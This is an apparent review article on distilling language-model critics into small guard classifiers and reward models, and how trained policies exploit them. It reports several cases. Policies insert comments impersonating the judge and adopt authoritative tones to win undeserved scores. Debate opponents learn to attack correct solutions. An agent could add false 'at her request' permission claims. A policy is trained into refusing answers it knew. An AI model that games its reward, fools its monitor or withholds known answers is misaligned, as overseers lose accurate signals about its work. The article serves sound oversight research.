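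The test includes 600 harmless prompts, many chosen because they look like violations, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program might.

| Model | Parameters | F1, standard test | F1, adversarial wording | False alarms on harmless prompts | Time on a desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (critic) | 8 billion | 55.6 | 58.8 | 4.8% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5 | 500 million | 50.3 | 56.8 | 3.8% | 128 ms |
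| DistilBERT | 66 million | 50.0 | 61.8 | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 49.9 | 59.6 | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| Word and letter counts | – | 52.9 | 53.3 | 25.2% | 1 ms |

The F1 scores are low partly because the model has to name the right kind of harm. The three neural students score within half a point of each other on the standard test, so a developer who looked only at that test would have no reason to avoid the smallest. But the smallest raises more than five times as many false alarms as the largest on the harmless prompts.

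Size may not explain the whole difference, since a guard can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer prompts. DistilBERT stopped 77.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 73.6% for Llama Guard and 70.8% for the Qwen student, so some of DistilBERT's extra false alarms come from being stricter. A fairer comparison would adjust each model's threshold so that all stopped the same share of harmful prompts. The Qwen student raised 23 false alarms and its critic raised 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

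The 128-millisecond figure is also for a compressed version of the Qwen student, which stores its weights less precisely and scores 46.7 on the standard test, compared with 50.3 for the uncompressed version. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues think the rounding shifts the model's scores slightly and flips decisions close to the threshold.

All the models did badly on harmful advice, catching only about 14% of it across the full test. The researchers blame the category's definition, because harmful advice reads much like ordinary advice and models of very different sizes do similarly badly on it. But the students all learned from the same critic, so they would probably miss the same advice it misses, whatever the cause.

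### Reasoning without writing it down

A guard can also save time by writing less. GuardReasoner, an 8-billion-parameter guard, writes about 270 tokens of reasoning before each verdict. It answers three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused, and whether the chatbot's reply is harmful. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from GuardReasoner's weights and trained the model to reason internally, removing the written reasoning for one question at a time. In place of that reasoning, the model feeds its internal state back to itself as the next input, on average once or twice before it answers.

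The time per input fell from 792 to 57 milliseconds, and F1 on harmful requests rose from 80.98 to 82.82. The model stayed the same size, so the result doesn't show that a small model can replace a large one. A control model trained only on the final labels was nearly as fast, at 68 milliseconds, but its average F1 over the three questions was about two points lower. The speedup therefore comes from not writing out the reasoning, and training on the reasoning improves accuracy.

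F1 on adversarial prompts, which are written to get past a guard, fell from 93.64 to 92.60 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 92.01 to 89.22 for a 1-billion-parameter version, although both had improved on the main test sets. F1 for a 3-billion-parameter version stayed about the same.

### Unfamiliar and disguised attacks

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests how well classifiers that need little compute detect jailbreaks in text unlike their training data. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The study used labels from public datasets, so it does not test distillation.

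LightGBM did almost as well as a fine-tuned language model, Gemma 2B, when the training and test prompts came from the same nine sources. LightGBM builds decision trees from counts of words and letter sequences, and its F1 was 96.8, against 97.4 for Gemma. A simpler word-counting classifier reached 96.4 in 3.4 milliseconds, at about one-eightieth of Gemma's cost. When the researchers trained on four of the sources and tested on the other five, LightGBM caught only 26% of the attacks and Gemma caught 66.5%.

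A common safeguard sends uncertain cases to a stronger model, but this doesn't catch the small classifier's confident mistakes. Majhi and colleagues report that their small classifier confidently let through 2,307 attacks, or 72% of those that were unlike its training data. That figure looks too high, because a second model that received only the uncertain cases caught 397 of those 2,307 attacks. At most 1,910, or 60% of the unfamiliar attacks, can therefore have been confident mistakes. Even so, the classifier was confidently wrong about most of the unfamiliar attacks.

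In another test, the researchers disguised the prompts with misspellings, digits in place of letters and invisible characters. LightGBM has an F1 of 94.8 in the main results, against 68.7 for Gemma, but only about 35 on disguised text in the appendix. Most likely, the higher LightGBM score comes from a version trained on disguised examples and the lower one from a version trained on plain text. Gemma also seems to have been trained on plain text, in which case LightGBM's lead came from its training data. A norm student may therefore gain more from a few examples of an unusual violation than from being larger.

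### Testing the line itself

A contrast pair consists of two nearly identical items with opposite correct answers, so a model cannot get both right just by recognizing the topic. *BoardSafety* (2026) uses such pairs to ask language models whether an operation is safe for a particular electronic circuit board. Gemma 3 12B was right 69% of the time overall. It scored 86% on operations within the board's limits, 77% on violations and 63% on cases near a limit.

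The model did worst on descriptions that left out information needed for a verdict. It recognized only 8 of 41 such cases and gave a definite verdict on the rest. None of the six models tested did better on these cases. A norm critic that made the same mistake would train its student to give definite verdicts when the description doesn't contain enough information for one.

These models were not distilled, so their scores show how hard it is to judge cases near the line, but not how much accuracy a student model loses there through distillation. Small classifiers also do poorly on hard cases. Jiminy Cricket's moral classifier scored 63.4% on a hard test set.

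Training on contrast pairs can help. *SafetyPairs* (2025) describes a method that edits unsafe images just enough to make them safe. Models classified these pairs less accurately than ordinary images. When small guards had only 2 to 32 training examples of each class, adding the edited images made them more accurate on unseen ordinary images. A developer of a norm student could likewise ask the critic to judge both "opens a sealed envelope addressed to Anna" and "opens a sealed envelope addressed to Anna, at her request".

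People sometimes disagree about where the line is. Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba, has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Liu and colleagues scored the same answers from its 8-billion-parameter version twice, counting "controversial" first as unsafe and then as safe. The share of harmful requests it caught dropped from 95% to 78%, so it had labeled about one harmful request in six "controversial". When that label counted as safe, F1 fell from 91.6 to 76.2 on one test set but rose from 68.5 to 82.7 on another, because the labels in the two test sets put the line in different places.

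Judge models also disagree near the line. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared the labels a GPT judge and a Llama judge gave to answers from small language models. The judges were consistent on clear answers and much less so on ambiguous ones, many of which were badly written. Some cases that seem borderline may therefore be ordinary actions described unclearly, and a developer can fix those by rewriting the descriptions.

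Disagreement also makes a student's errors harder to count. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes many of its guard's apparent misses to annotators who labelled borderline prompts as harmful out of caution. The guard's false alarms were mostly real mistakes. Its developers have an interest in explaining the misses this way, but independent reviewers could check the explanation by relabelling the disputed prompts without seeing the guard's answers.

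A better standard is how well people agree with each other. *CG-Probes* (2026) describes very small classifiers that grade patients' questions, trained partly on a language model's labels. On one scale, oncologists agreed with one another at 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-5.4 agreed with the clinicians' labels at 0.73, and the small classifier agreed with them at 0.65. On another scale, the oncologists' figure was 0.82, GPT-5.4's was 0.84 and the small classifier's was 0.58. Unclear questions can't explain the small classifier's shortfall on the second scale, since both the oncologists and GPT-5.4 judged them fairly consistently.

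### What a yes or no leaves out

A soft label preserves the critic's uncertainty, which a hard yes/no label discards. If a critic assigns a 55% probability that glancing at an unfolded letter is unacceptable and a 99% probability that opening a sealed one is, soft labels let the developer give the glance a smaller penalty or query the critic about it again.

Soft labels don't guarantee that the student's probabilities will be reliable. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that distillation can transfer accuracy without calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. A student might give 0.6 to cases its critic labels with near certainty. Developers who plan to use the scores as probabilities need to check their calibration separately from the accuracy of the verdicts.

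Comparisons lose information too. Suppose the critic rates actions out of ten and gives 9 to leaving the letter in the tray, 7 to glancing at it and 1 to opening it. A record of which action is better says "tray" in both comparisons, although the margins are 2 and 8 points. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, train the student to reproduce the margin:

$$\big[(g(s,a)-g(s,b))-(t(s,a)-t(s,b))\big]^2$$

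Here $t$ is the critic's rating and $g$ is the student's score. This loss is lowest when the gap between the student's scores equals the gap between the critic's ratings, so the size of the student's gap reflects the size of the critic's. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, keeps falling on a single comparison as the student's gap widens. With either loss, the developer still has to decide where a penalty should begin.

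Zhou and colleagues' student models judge the quality of chatbot answers rather than norms. One student, with 3 billion parameters, learned from GPT-4o using data based on 10,000 instructions. In RM-Bench, one of the tests, the model has to pick the better of two answers. The better answer is longer and more impressively formatted in the easy pairs, while the worse answer is in the hard pairs.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
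|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the critic | 83.8% | 70.9% | 48.2% |
| Student trained on choices alone | 91.9% | 62.3% | 13.6% |
| Student trained with RM-Distiller | 86.4% | 64.8% | 32.2% |

The student trained on choices alone gets 13.6% on the hard pairs, where guessing would score 50%, so it must usually be choosing the answer that looks better. This would also explain why it beats GPT-4o on the easy pairs. GPT-4o seems to have a much milder version of the same bias. An agent trained on that student's reward could score well by making its answers longer and tidier without making them more correct.

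Besides margins, RM-Distiller uses contrast pairs, which GPT-4o creates by rewriting a bad answer with as few changes as possible. In one example, the only change to a wrong answer about Python lists is from `L[0]` to `L[-1]`. The method also keeps training the student to generate text, so that it doesn't lose its general command of language. Across two critics and two benchmarks, margins alone raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and the rewritten pairs added another 1.5 to 4.1. The paper gives the hard-pair score only for the full method, so how much of that improvement came from margins is unknown.

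The safety questions in RewardBench, another benchmark, come closest to norms. Accuracy on them rose from 69.3% with choices alone to 84.1% with the full method. GPT-4o scored 87.8%.

Zhou and colleagues discard rewritten pairs whose ratings are too close together, to get clear contrasts. This step would need to change for a dataset about norms, because many of the discarded pairs would be borderline cases, and a student model that never trained on them would be unreliable on such cases.

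### When the agent moves to the line

Suppose a student is right on 950 of 1,000 test actions. Only 100 of the actions are borderline, and it gets 70 of those right, along with 880 of the other 900. Training then changes the agent's behaviour until 600 of every 1,000 actions are borderline. If the student is as accurate as before on each kind, it gets

$$0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times \frac{880}{900} \approx 0.81$$

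of them right. Its accuracy has dropped from 95% to about 81%, and its errors have risen from 50 per 1,000 actions to 189.

The kind of error also matters. If half of the 100 borderline test actions were violations, and the student's 30 mistakes were split evenly between allowing violations and blocking harmless actions, then it allowed 50 actions, 15 of which were violations. An agent that learns to take only the borderline actions the student allows would break a norm in 30% of them. With 600 such actions per 1,000, it would commit 180 violations, none of them penalized. The number could be higher if the violations earn more task reward than the harmless actions.

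The figure of 60% is invented, and none of the guard studies trained an agent, so they can't show how far a real one would drift. But a penalty with a threshold gives it a reason to. Let $x$ measure how closely the agent inspects an envelope, from 0 for putting it straight in the tray to 1 for opening it. In between, it might read the address or hold the envelope up to a lamp. Closer inspection helps with filing, so let the task reward be $x$. Let the student's score for unacceptability be $x^2$, with a penalty of 2 points whenever the score exceeds 0.5:

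$$r = x - 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[x^2 > 0.5]$$

More inspection earns more reward, without penalty, up to the line at $x \approx 0.71$. Beyond it, the agent loses 2 points and can gain at most 0.29, so the best policy is to inspect right up to the line and stop.

Now suppose the critic would have drawn the line at 0.65. If the test actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the student and the critic disagree on only 6% of them, those between 0.65 and 0.71. But the trained agent settles at 0.71, so the student wrongly allows nearly everything it does. (An agent whose actions vary at random would keep a little further back, since it would sometimes overshoot and pay the penalty.)

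A penalty that grows with the score can keep the agent further from the line. With $r = x - 2x^2$, the reward is highest at $x = 0.25$, well inside both lines. But the penalty has to be large enough. With $r = x - 0.5x^2$, the agent gets the most reward by opening every letter, whereas a threshold penalty of 0.5 would still have stopped it at the line. A gradual penalty also adds the noise in the student's scores to the reward, as the raw scores did in Jiminy Cricket.

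A developer can instead keep using a threshold but set it lower. If the penalty starts at a score of 0.3, the agent stops at $x \approx 0.55$, which is inside the critic's line even though the student's line was too lenient. However, the student then also penalizes acceptable actions between 0.55 and 0.65.

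## Training directly against the language model

If the critic had set the penalty directly in the envelope example, the agent would have stopped at the critic's line instead of the student's. An agent trained directly against the critic can't exploit a student's errors in copying the critic, but it can still exploit the critic's own errors.

### Rating each answer as the policy produces it

Lee and colleagues published an early comparison of the two approaches in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They argue that a distilled reward model, trained on the starting policy's outputs, becomes stale, or less reliable, as the policy changes. Retraining it on fresh outputs helps but takes time. An off-the-shelf language model avoids this problem because it never depended on the old policy's outputs.

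In their alternative, direct-RLAIF (short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10. The researchers read off the probability $P(i)$ that the model gave to each rating $i$ and took the average:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \cdot P(i)$$

The reward was $s$, the probability-weighted average rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the model assigns probabilities of 50% to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, $s$ is 7.7. An answer that shifts a little probability from 7 to 8 earns a slightly higher reward, even if 7 remains the most likely rating. A norm critic that split its probability evenly between 2 and 9 would produce an average of 5.5, as would one that split it evenly between 5 and 6, so an act that might be a serious violation could get the same score as a mildly untidy one.

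Lee and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one policy directly on scores from PaLM 2 XS, a model of the same size as the policy, and another with a reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's feedback. People preferred the directly trained policy's summary to the other's in 60% of comparisons. They preferred the directly trained policy's summary to the starting policy's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained with the reward model.

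The researchers suggest that direct scoring won because it skipped distillation and avoided staleness. But they also changed the question. The direct method rated one summary at a time, while the reward model learned from comparisons between two, which PaLM 2 XS was bad at. It often chose by position, and it matched human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs, against 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2. Rating summaries singly removes the position problem. (Another difference favoured the reward model, since PaLM 2 XS wrote out its reasoning before comparing summaries but not before rating one.)

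The result is also weak evidence about small reward models, because this one was as large as the labeller it learned from. It matched held-out human preferences 66.4% of the time, so it doesn't seem to be less accurate than the labeller, although the two were tested on different sets of pairs. Measuring staleness would require comparing the reward model's scores with the labeller's on outputs from early and late in training.

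The 60% figure also doesn't measure the effect of training for too long. Lee and colleagues picked the final version of each policy from four promising candidates, using another language model's comparisons and their own reading of a dozen examples. If a version had begun to exploit the scorer, they could have discarded it before any rater saw it. They tried direct scoring on summaries and helpful conversation, but not on their harmlessness task, which is the closest of the three to norms.

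### The price of keeping the large judge

*DecomposeRL* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, in which a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to check a claim against a document by breaking the claim into smaller questions. In the standard version, the language model Qwen3-32B judged the questions and answers throughout training. In the other version, eight classifiers of about 400 million parameters each, trained on labels from earlier Qwen calls, judged them instead. The 7-billion-parameter model was otherwise trained the same way.

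| | Qwen3-32B as judge | Eight small classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Processor-hours for one training run | 240 | 48 |
| Accuracy on nine familiar benchmarks | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy on CoverBench (unfamiliar) | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| Accuracy on LLM-AggreFact (unfamiliar) | 77.0% | 76.4% |

Training the classifiers took another 24 processor-hours, but they only had to be trained once. Direct judging gained between 0.5 and 1.5 points, but used more than three times the computation on the first run and five times on each later run. Each version was run only once, so the gains could be partly chance.

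The classifiers may have had unusually good training data. If the earlier Qwen calls came from a complete training run, the labels already covered the kind of output a policy produces late in training, so the classifiers were less likely to lose accuracy as the policy changed. The 24 hours also exclude the time spent on those calls. Checking a claim against a document usually has a definite answer, so the half-point loss may not carry over to borderline questions about norms.

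### Rising reward, falling accuracy

A fixed language model can't go stale from training on old outputs, but a policy can still move towards outputs that the model misjudges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) observed this on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They chose mathematics because they could check the judge against known answers, which they used only for measurement in the main experiments.

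The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The researchers sampled the judge's verdict on each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts that the final answer was correct. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so for most of the run the judge was grading a model that was better at math than it was.

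The judge's reward rose throughout training, but true accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The policy had learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or another participant. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Although the judge was unchanged, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

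To counter this, Kenton and colleagues trained the policy through debate. The same model also played an opponent, which read each solution and argued that it was wrong. The judge read both sides before voting. If a share $r$ of the votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of $r$ and the opponent received $1-r$. Developers use the opponent only to improve the training reward and discard it afterwards.

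With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer. A policy trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. The researchers care more about the stability than about the two extra points. Without true answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and a method that collapses afterwards is dangerous to run for long.

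In debate, an opponent that could write at any length produced long critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer. In one version they told the opponent to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway, because only attacks earned reward. With norms, such an opponent could persuade the judge that putting a letter in the tray is an invasion of privacy. Kenton and colleagues warn that value judgements may behave differently from mathematics, where a persuasive argument can at least be checked against the calculations.

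Two cheaper measures led to faster hacking. In one, the judge saw two solutions and had to choose the better one, and it responded to features other than correctness. In the other, the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and kept its answers under fifty words, which is much the same as shortening a critic's answers to save money. An extra round, in which the solver replied to the opponent, made up for most of the lost accuracy but added more text to generate and judge.

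In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that every policy they trained alone against a language-model judge learned to hack it. They hypothesize that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. Their experiments support this for judges weaker than the policy. A household agent with a small policy and a much larger critic is safer, at least until the developer upgrades the agent.

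The same pattern has appeared outside mathematics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The model's score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72%, while its score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked and then declined. The stronger judge is only a proxy for the truth, so some of the decline could be ordinary disagreement between the two judges, but such disagreement probably wouldn't grow with training.

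### A mild doubt becomes a rule

A policy can also pick up a critic's mistakes without gaining anything from them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer the judge accepted earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

One set of runs trained Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama answered correctly. The judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of the questions about 187 other former-state capitals that it could name before. It still answered nearly all the questions about present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94%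 of the former states it had refused, so training had taught it to withhold capitals it could still name.

The judge gave Rome a 96% chance of being the right capital for the Roman Republic, but Yue and Vance had set it to accept only answers it rated above 98%, to discourage guessing. The policy refused even most of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted.

To check that the twelve verdicts were the cause, the researchers replaced the judge with a stored copy of another judge's rejections and edited only those twelve. Llama refused 31% of the unseen former-state capitals when none of the twelve were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. The verdicts had this effect whether they came from a live judge or a copy, so training directly against the judge does not protect against an error that a student would have inherited. A majority vote of five judges did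 not protect against it either, because they shared the same uncertainty.

A norm critic with a slight bias against handling other people's post could have a similar effect. If the developer sets a strict threshold, the tidying agent may learn to leave all letters where they lie, including those it could safely put in the tray. This might not show up in overall figures. In the experiment, policies trained on the judges' verdicts refused about as many known answers as policies trained with equally frequent random rejections (25.5 and 26.6 per 100 new questions), but the refusals were concentrated in different places.

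Errors about single answers spread much less. On training questions, judges rewarded their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. An occasional odd verdict from the critic therefore seems less dangerous than even a slight, consistent bias about one kind of action.

### Text addressed to the critic

The comments that impersonated the judge point to a weakness that a small classifier might not share. A language-model critic receives both the developer's instructions and the agent's output as text, and it is trained to follow instructions, so a sentence in the output claiming that a reviewer has already approved the action could influence its verdict. A classifier is trained only to turn text into a score, not to follow instructions, and it writes no reasoning that the sentence could steer. This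 difference is still a hypothesis for norm critics and the small models trained on their judgments. The closest tests concern judges that compare a mathematical answer with the correct one.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on 471 problems, using thirteen kinds of worthless answer designed to fool them. Many judges that write text before their verdict were easy to fool, and one small math model accepted one kind of worthless answer 78% of the time. Two versions of xVerify, a small model that gives its verdict directly, accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds. Huang and colleagues then trained a policy with xVerify's verdicts as the reward. They saw no reward hacking, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of the score from a GPT-4o check throughout training.

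They got a different result with a judge they fine-tuned themselves to reason about each answer before giving a verdict. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on a fixed test, but the policy began to exploit it after about 450 training steps, and accuracy later collapsed.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) ran a similar comparison with several judges. Their small policy almost never produced the known tricks unprompted, so they mixed examples of them into its preparatory training. On hard problems, the policy exploited xVerify in none of three runs and the other three main judges in seven of nine runs.

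xVerify's resistance is encouraging for small classifiers, but it doesn't settle the hypothesis. Writing before the verdict doesn't always make a judge easy to fool. Qwen2.5-72B, a large general model that writes text before its verdict, accepted on average only 1.2% of the worthless answers that Huang and colleagues gave it, while a mathematical model of the same size accepted 12.0%. xVerify's resistance may therefore owe as much to its training data as to its direct verdicts. It also had an easier task than a norm student, because it could compare each answer with the correct one.

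Whether a policy exploits a flaw also depends on how often it stumbles on it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the number of answers per training step, $N$, by the share $p$ that use a trick and the share $q$ of those that the judge accepts:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot q$$

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 1% of them and works 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. A trick that appears in 4% and works 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times, so the policy should learn it sooner even though the judge catches it more often. In all twelve main runs where the policy exploited a trick, it started with the one with the highest exposure. That trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. Testing the judge alone can therefore lead a developer to fix the wrong flaw first.

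Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where honest answers rarely earned any reward, so a trick that the language model accepted earned more than most other answers. An agent that can rarely finish its task within the norms would be in the same position.

A norm student might also accept a false claim of permission for reasons unrelated to following instructions. Suppose its training data include contrast pairs in which opening Anna's envelope is unacceptable, but opening it at her request is fine. The student should learn that permission changes the verdict. If the agent writes its own action descriptions, it can add "at her request" to every one, and the student will approve.

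The simplest form of this trick would not work on the critic or the student if something other than the agent wrote the description. In NetHack the game writes the messages, and in a house a separate captioning program could describe what the agent does. The agent might still mislead both models by leaving a note on the desk saying that Anna has given permission, because the captioning program would include the note.

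## A 2026 test of copied judges: which mistakes the policy exploits

To find out whether a student is easier to exploit than its critic, researchers can train policies on the student and have the critic rescore what they produce. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale did this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using language models that answer users' requests. They had the critic score general answer quality and told it to look first at how closely an answer followed the instruction, then at several other criteria, including harmlessness. The results therefore apply to norms only by analogy, but no other experiment comes as close to testing a distilled judge against a policy trained to maximize its scores.

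### A large model in place of people

The method comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how long a developer can train a policy on a reward model before the answers get worse. Measuring this with human raters would have taken too many ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained student reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained a policy on a student's scores and had the 6-billion-parameter model score the same answers. They treated its scores as the truth because it had supplied all the labels.

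The student's score kept rising during training, but the true score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the curve in terms of how far the policy has moved from its starting point:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{init})}$$

The KL divergence under the root measures how much the trained policy's output probabilities differ from the original ones. It takes the trained policy's answers and averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. For reinforcement learning, the true reward follows

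$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy gains early on and $\beta$ how fast the gain wears away. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The reward is back at its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as far out. In these experiments the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far, a developer who trains 2.7 times as long as the best stopping point loses everything the training had gained.

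With a larger student, the reward still peaks, but at a higher value and a larger $d$. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for students of every size, while $\beta$ fell as they grew. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ (an invented value), the reward peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 with $\beta = 0.5$, and at 1.79 when $d$ is 4.5 with $\beta = 0.4$. More labels also helped, though students of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many labels made a difference, but going over the same labels four times did not.

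Why does the true reward fall, rather than just level off? Random noise in the student's scores can't be the whole reason. Suppose the student's score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each extra point of student score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true score. If the noise varies as much as the truth does, that is half a point. The policy would improve more slowly than its scores suggested, but it would go on improving. Gao and colleagues put the fall down mainly to distribution shift. A student may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

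One of their published examples is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? When the student picked the best of ten answers, it picked "A sponge", with a student score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. From a hundred answers it picked one about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and which had a true score of −0.34. (From 30,000 it picked a pothole, with a true score of 0.55. Single questions don't follow the curve neatly.)

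Gao and colleagues point out that this design treats the large model's labels as correct by definition, so the experiment can detect the student's own errors but not those it inherits from the large model. They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

### Copying gpt-oss-120b

The critic in the 2026 experiment was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It labelled about 164,000 examples, giving each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The answers came from a pool of existing language models, so the students were not trained on the kind of answers a policy produces late in training. After early trials produced answers designed to win high scores, Liu and colleagues instructed the critic to rate such answers as very poor.

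The students were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Score-only students learned to output only the score. Reasoning students, which went up to 8 billion parameters, learned to write out the critic's reasoning and then the score. They then had a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the critic's. This mostly fixed bad formatting, which had spoiled 5% to 10% of their outputs.

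Three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, trained against these students on about 117,000 instructions that the students had not seen, usually for 1,000 steps or more. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as in Lee and colleagues' direct method. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b rescored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out instructions.

### Similar agreement, opposite outcomes

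Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha on 738 examples from the same collection as the training data. For numerical scores, this statistic compares the squared gaps between two judges' scores with the squared gaps that chance would produce. On the scale used here, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so an alpha of 88 means the squared gaps are 12% of the chance level.

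| Student | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | How gpt-oss-120b scored the policies trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, 1.7B to 14B | 83 to 88 | Rose, then fell steeply |
| Score only, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Same pattern |
| Reasoning learned without the critic's, 4B | 85.1 | Same pattern |
| Reasoning learned without the critic's, 8B | 86.0 | Same pattern |
| Critic's reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | High to the end |
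| Critic's reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | High to the end |

(The paper's chart and its tables give different agreement figures for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning student. The 89.3 is from the tables.)

A student's agreement with the critic on the test hardly predicted how well it would hold up against a policy. The 4-billion-parameter student that copied the critic's reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter one that didn't were within a tenth of a point of each other in agreement, yet their policies ended up at opposite ends of the critic's scale. The student with rubrics had the highest agreement, but it was among those the policies exploited.

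*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which used reward models to train policies for creative writing, also found that accuracy on familiar data does not by itself predict how well training goes. Partly trained reward models sometimes produced better policies than fully trained ones. In Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard mathematics problems, a policy exploited a fine-tuned judge in all three attempts, but exploited the model it was fine-tuned from in only one. The fine-tuned judge was nevertheless more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%).

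### Score-only students

Every policy trained on a score-only student exploited it. Most got the student's maximum score of 9, while the critic's score for the same answers fell. Increasing the student's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters delayed this fall and let the critic's score peak higher first, much as the 2022 curves would suggest, but did not prevent it.

Liu and colleagues then tried to prevent the exploitation with rubrics. For each instruction, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of what a good answer should contain. The largest score-only student received this rubric both during its own training and while it scored the policies. Rubrics raised the untrained 14-billion-parameter model's agreement from 42 to 61. After the model had trained on the critic's scores, rubrics added only two points, and the policies exploited it as before.

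They also tried a KL penalty, a common safeguard against over-optimization that deducts reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. They tested four strengths, the largest a hundred times the smallest, on the 14-billion-parameter student and the Llama policy, and the critic's scores fell at all four. Gao and colleagues had found the same thing four years earlier. In their runs, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty slowed it down, so the penalty worked like stopping early, which is useful only to someone who knows where to stop.

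Learning to reason didn't help on its own either. Two students skipped copying the critic's reasoning and learned by reinforcement alone to write reasoning that led to the critic's score. Policies exploited them just as they had exploited the score-only students. The untrained Qwen3 4B in its reasoning mode was no better as a reward model. It soon gave the policies trained on it higher scores, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose little.

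The policy exploited the score-only students first, which weakens the idea that writing nothing before a verdict makes a student harder to manipulate. But these students are still language models that read a prompt full of instructions, and a plain classifier might behave differently.

### Answers that fooled the critic too

Policies trained on the students that had copied the critic's reasoning learned to write text that misled a judge into giving undeserved high scores. The critic's scores for these policies kept rising, slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000 and then fast, so the training looked successful until the researchers read the answers. Liu and colleagues checked 100 answers from the Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter student and found that it used the same strategy consistently.

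The critic gave these answers high scores despite the rule against answers designed to get high scores. Its developers had also trained it to resist instructions hidden in the text it reads. The researchers reworded and rearranged the critic's instructions several times, eventually targeting this specific strategy, but the critic still failed to detect it.

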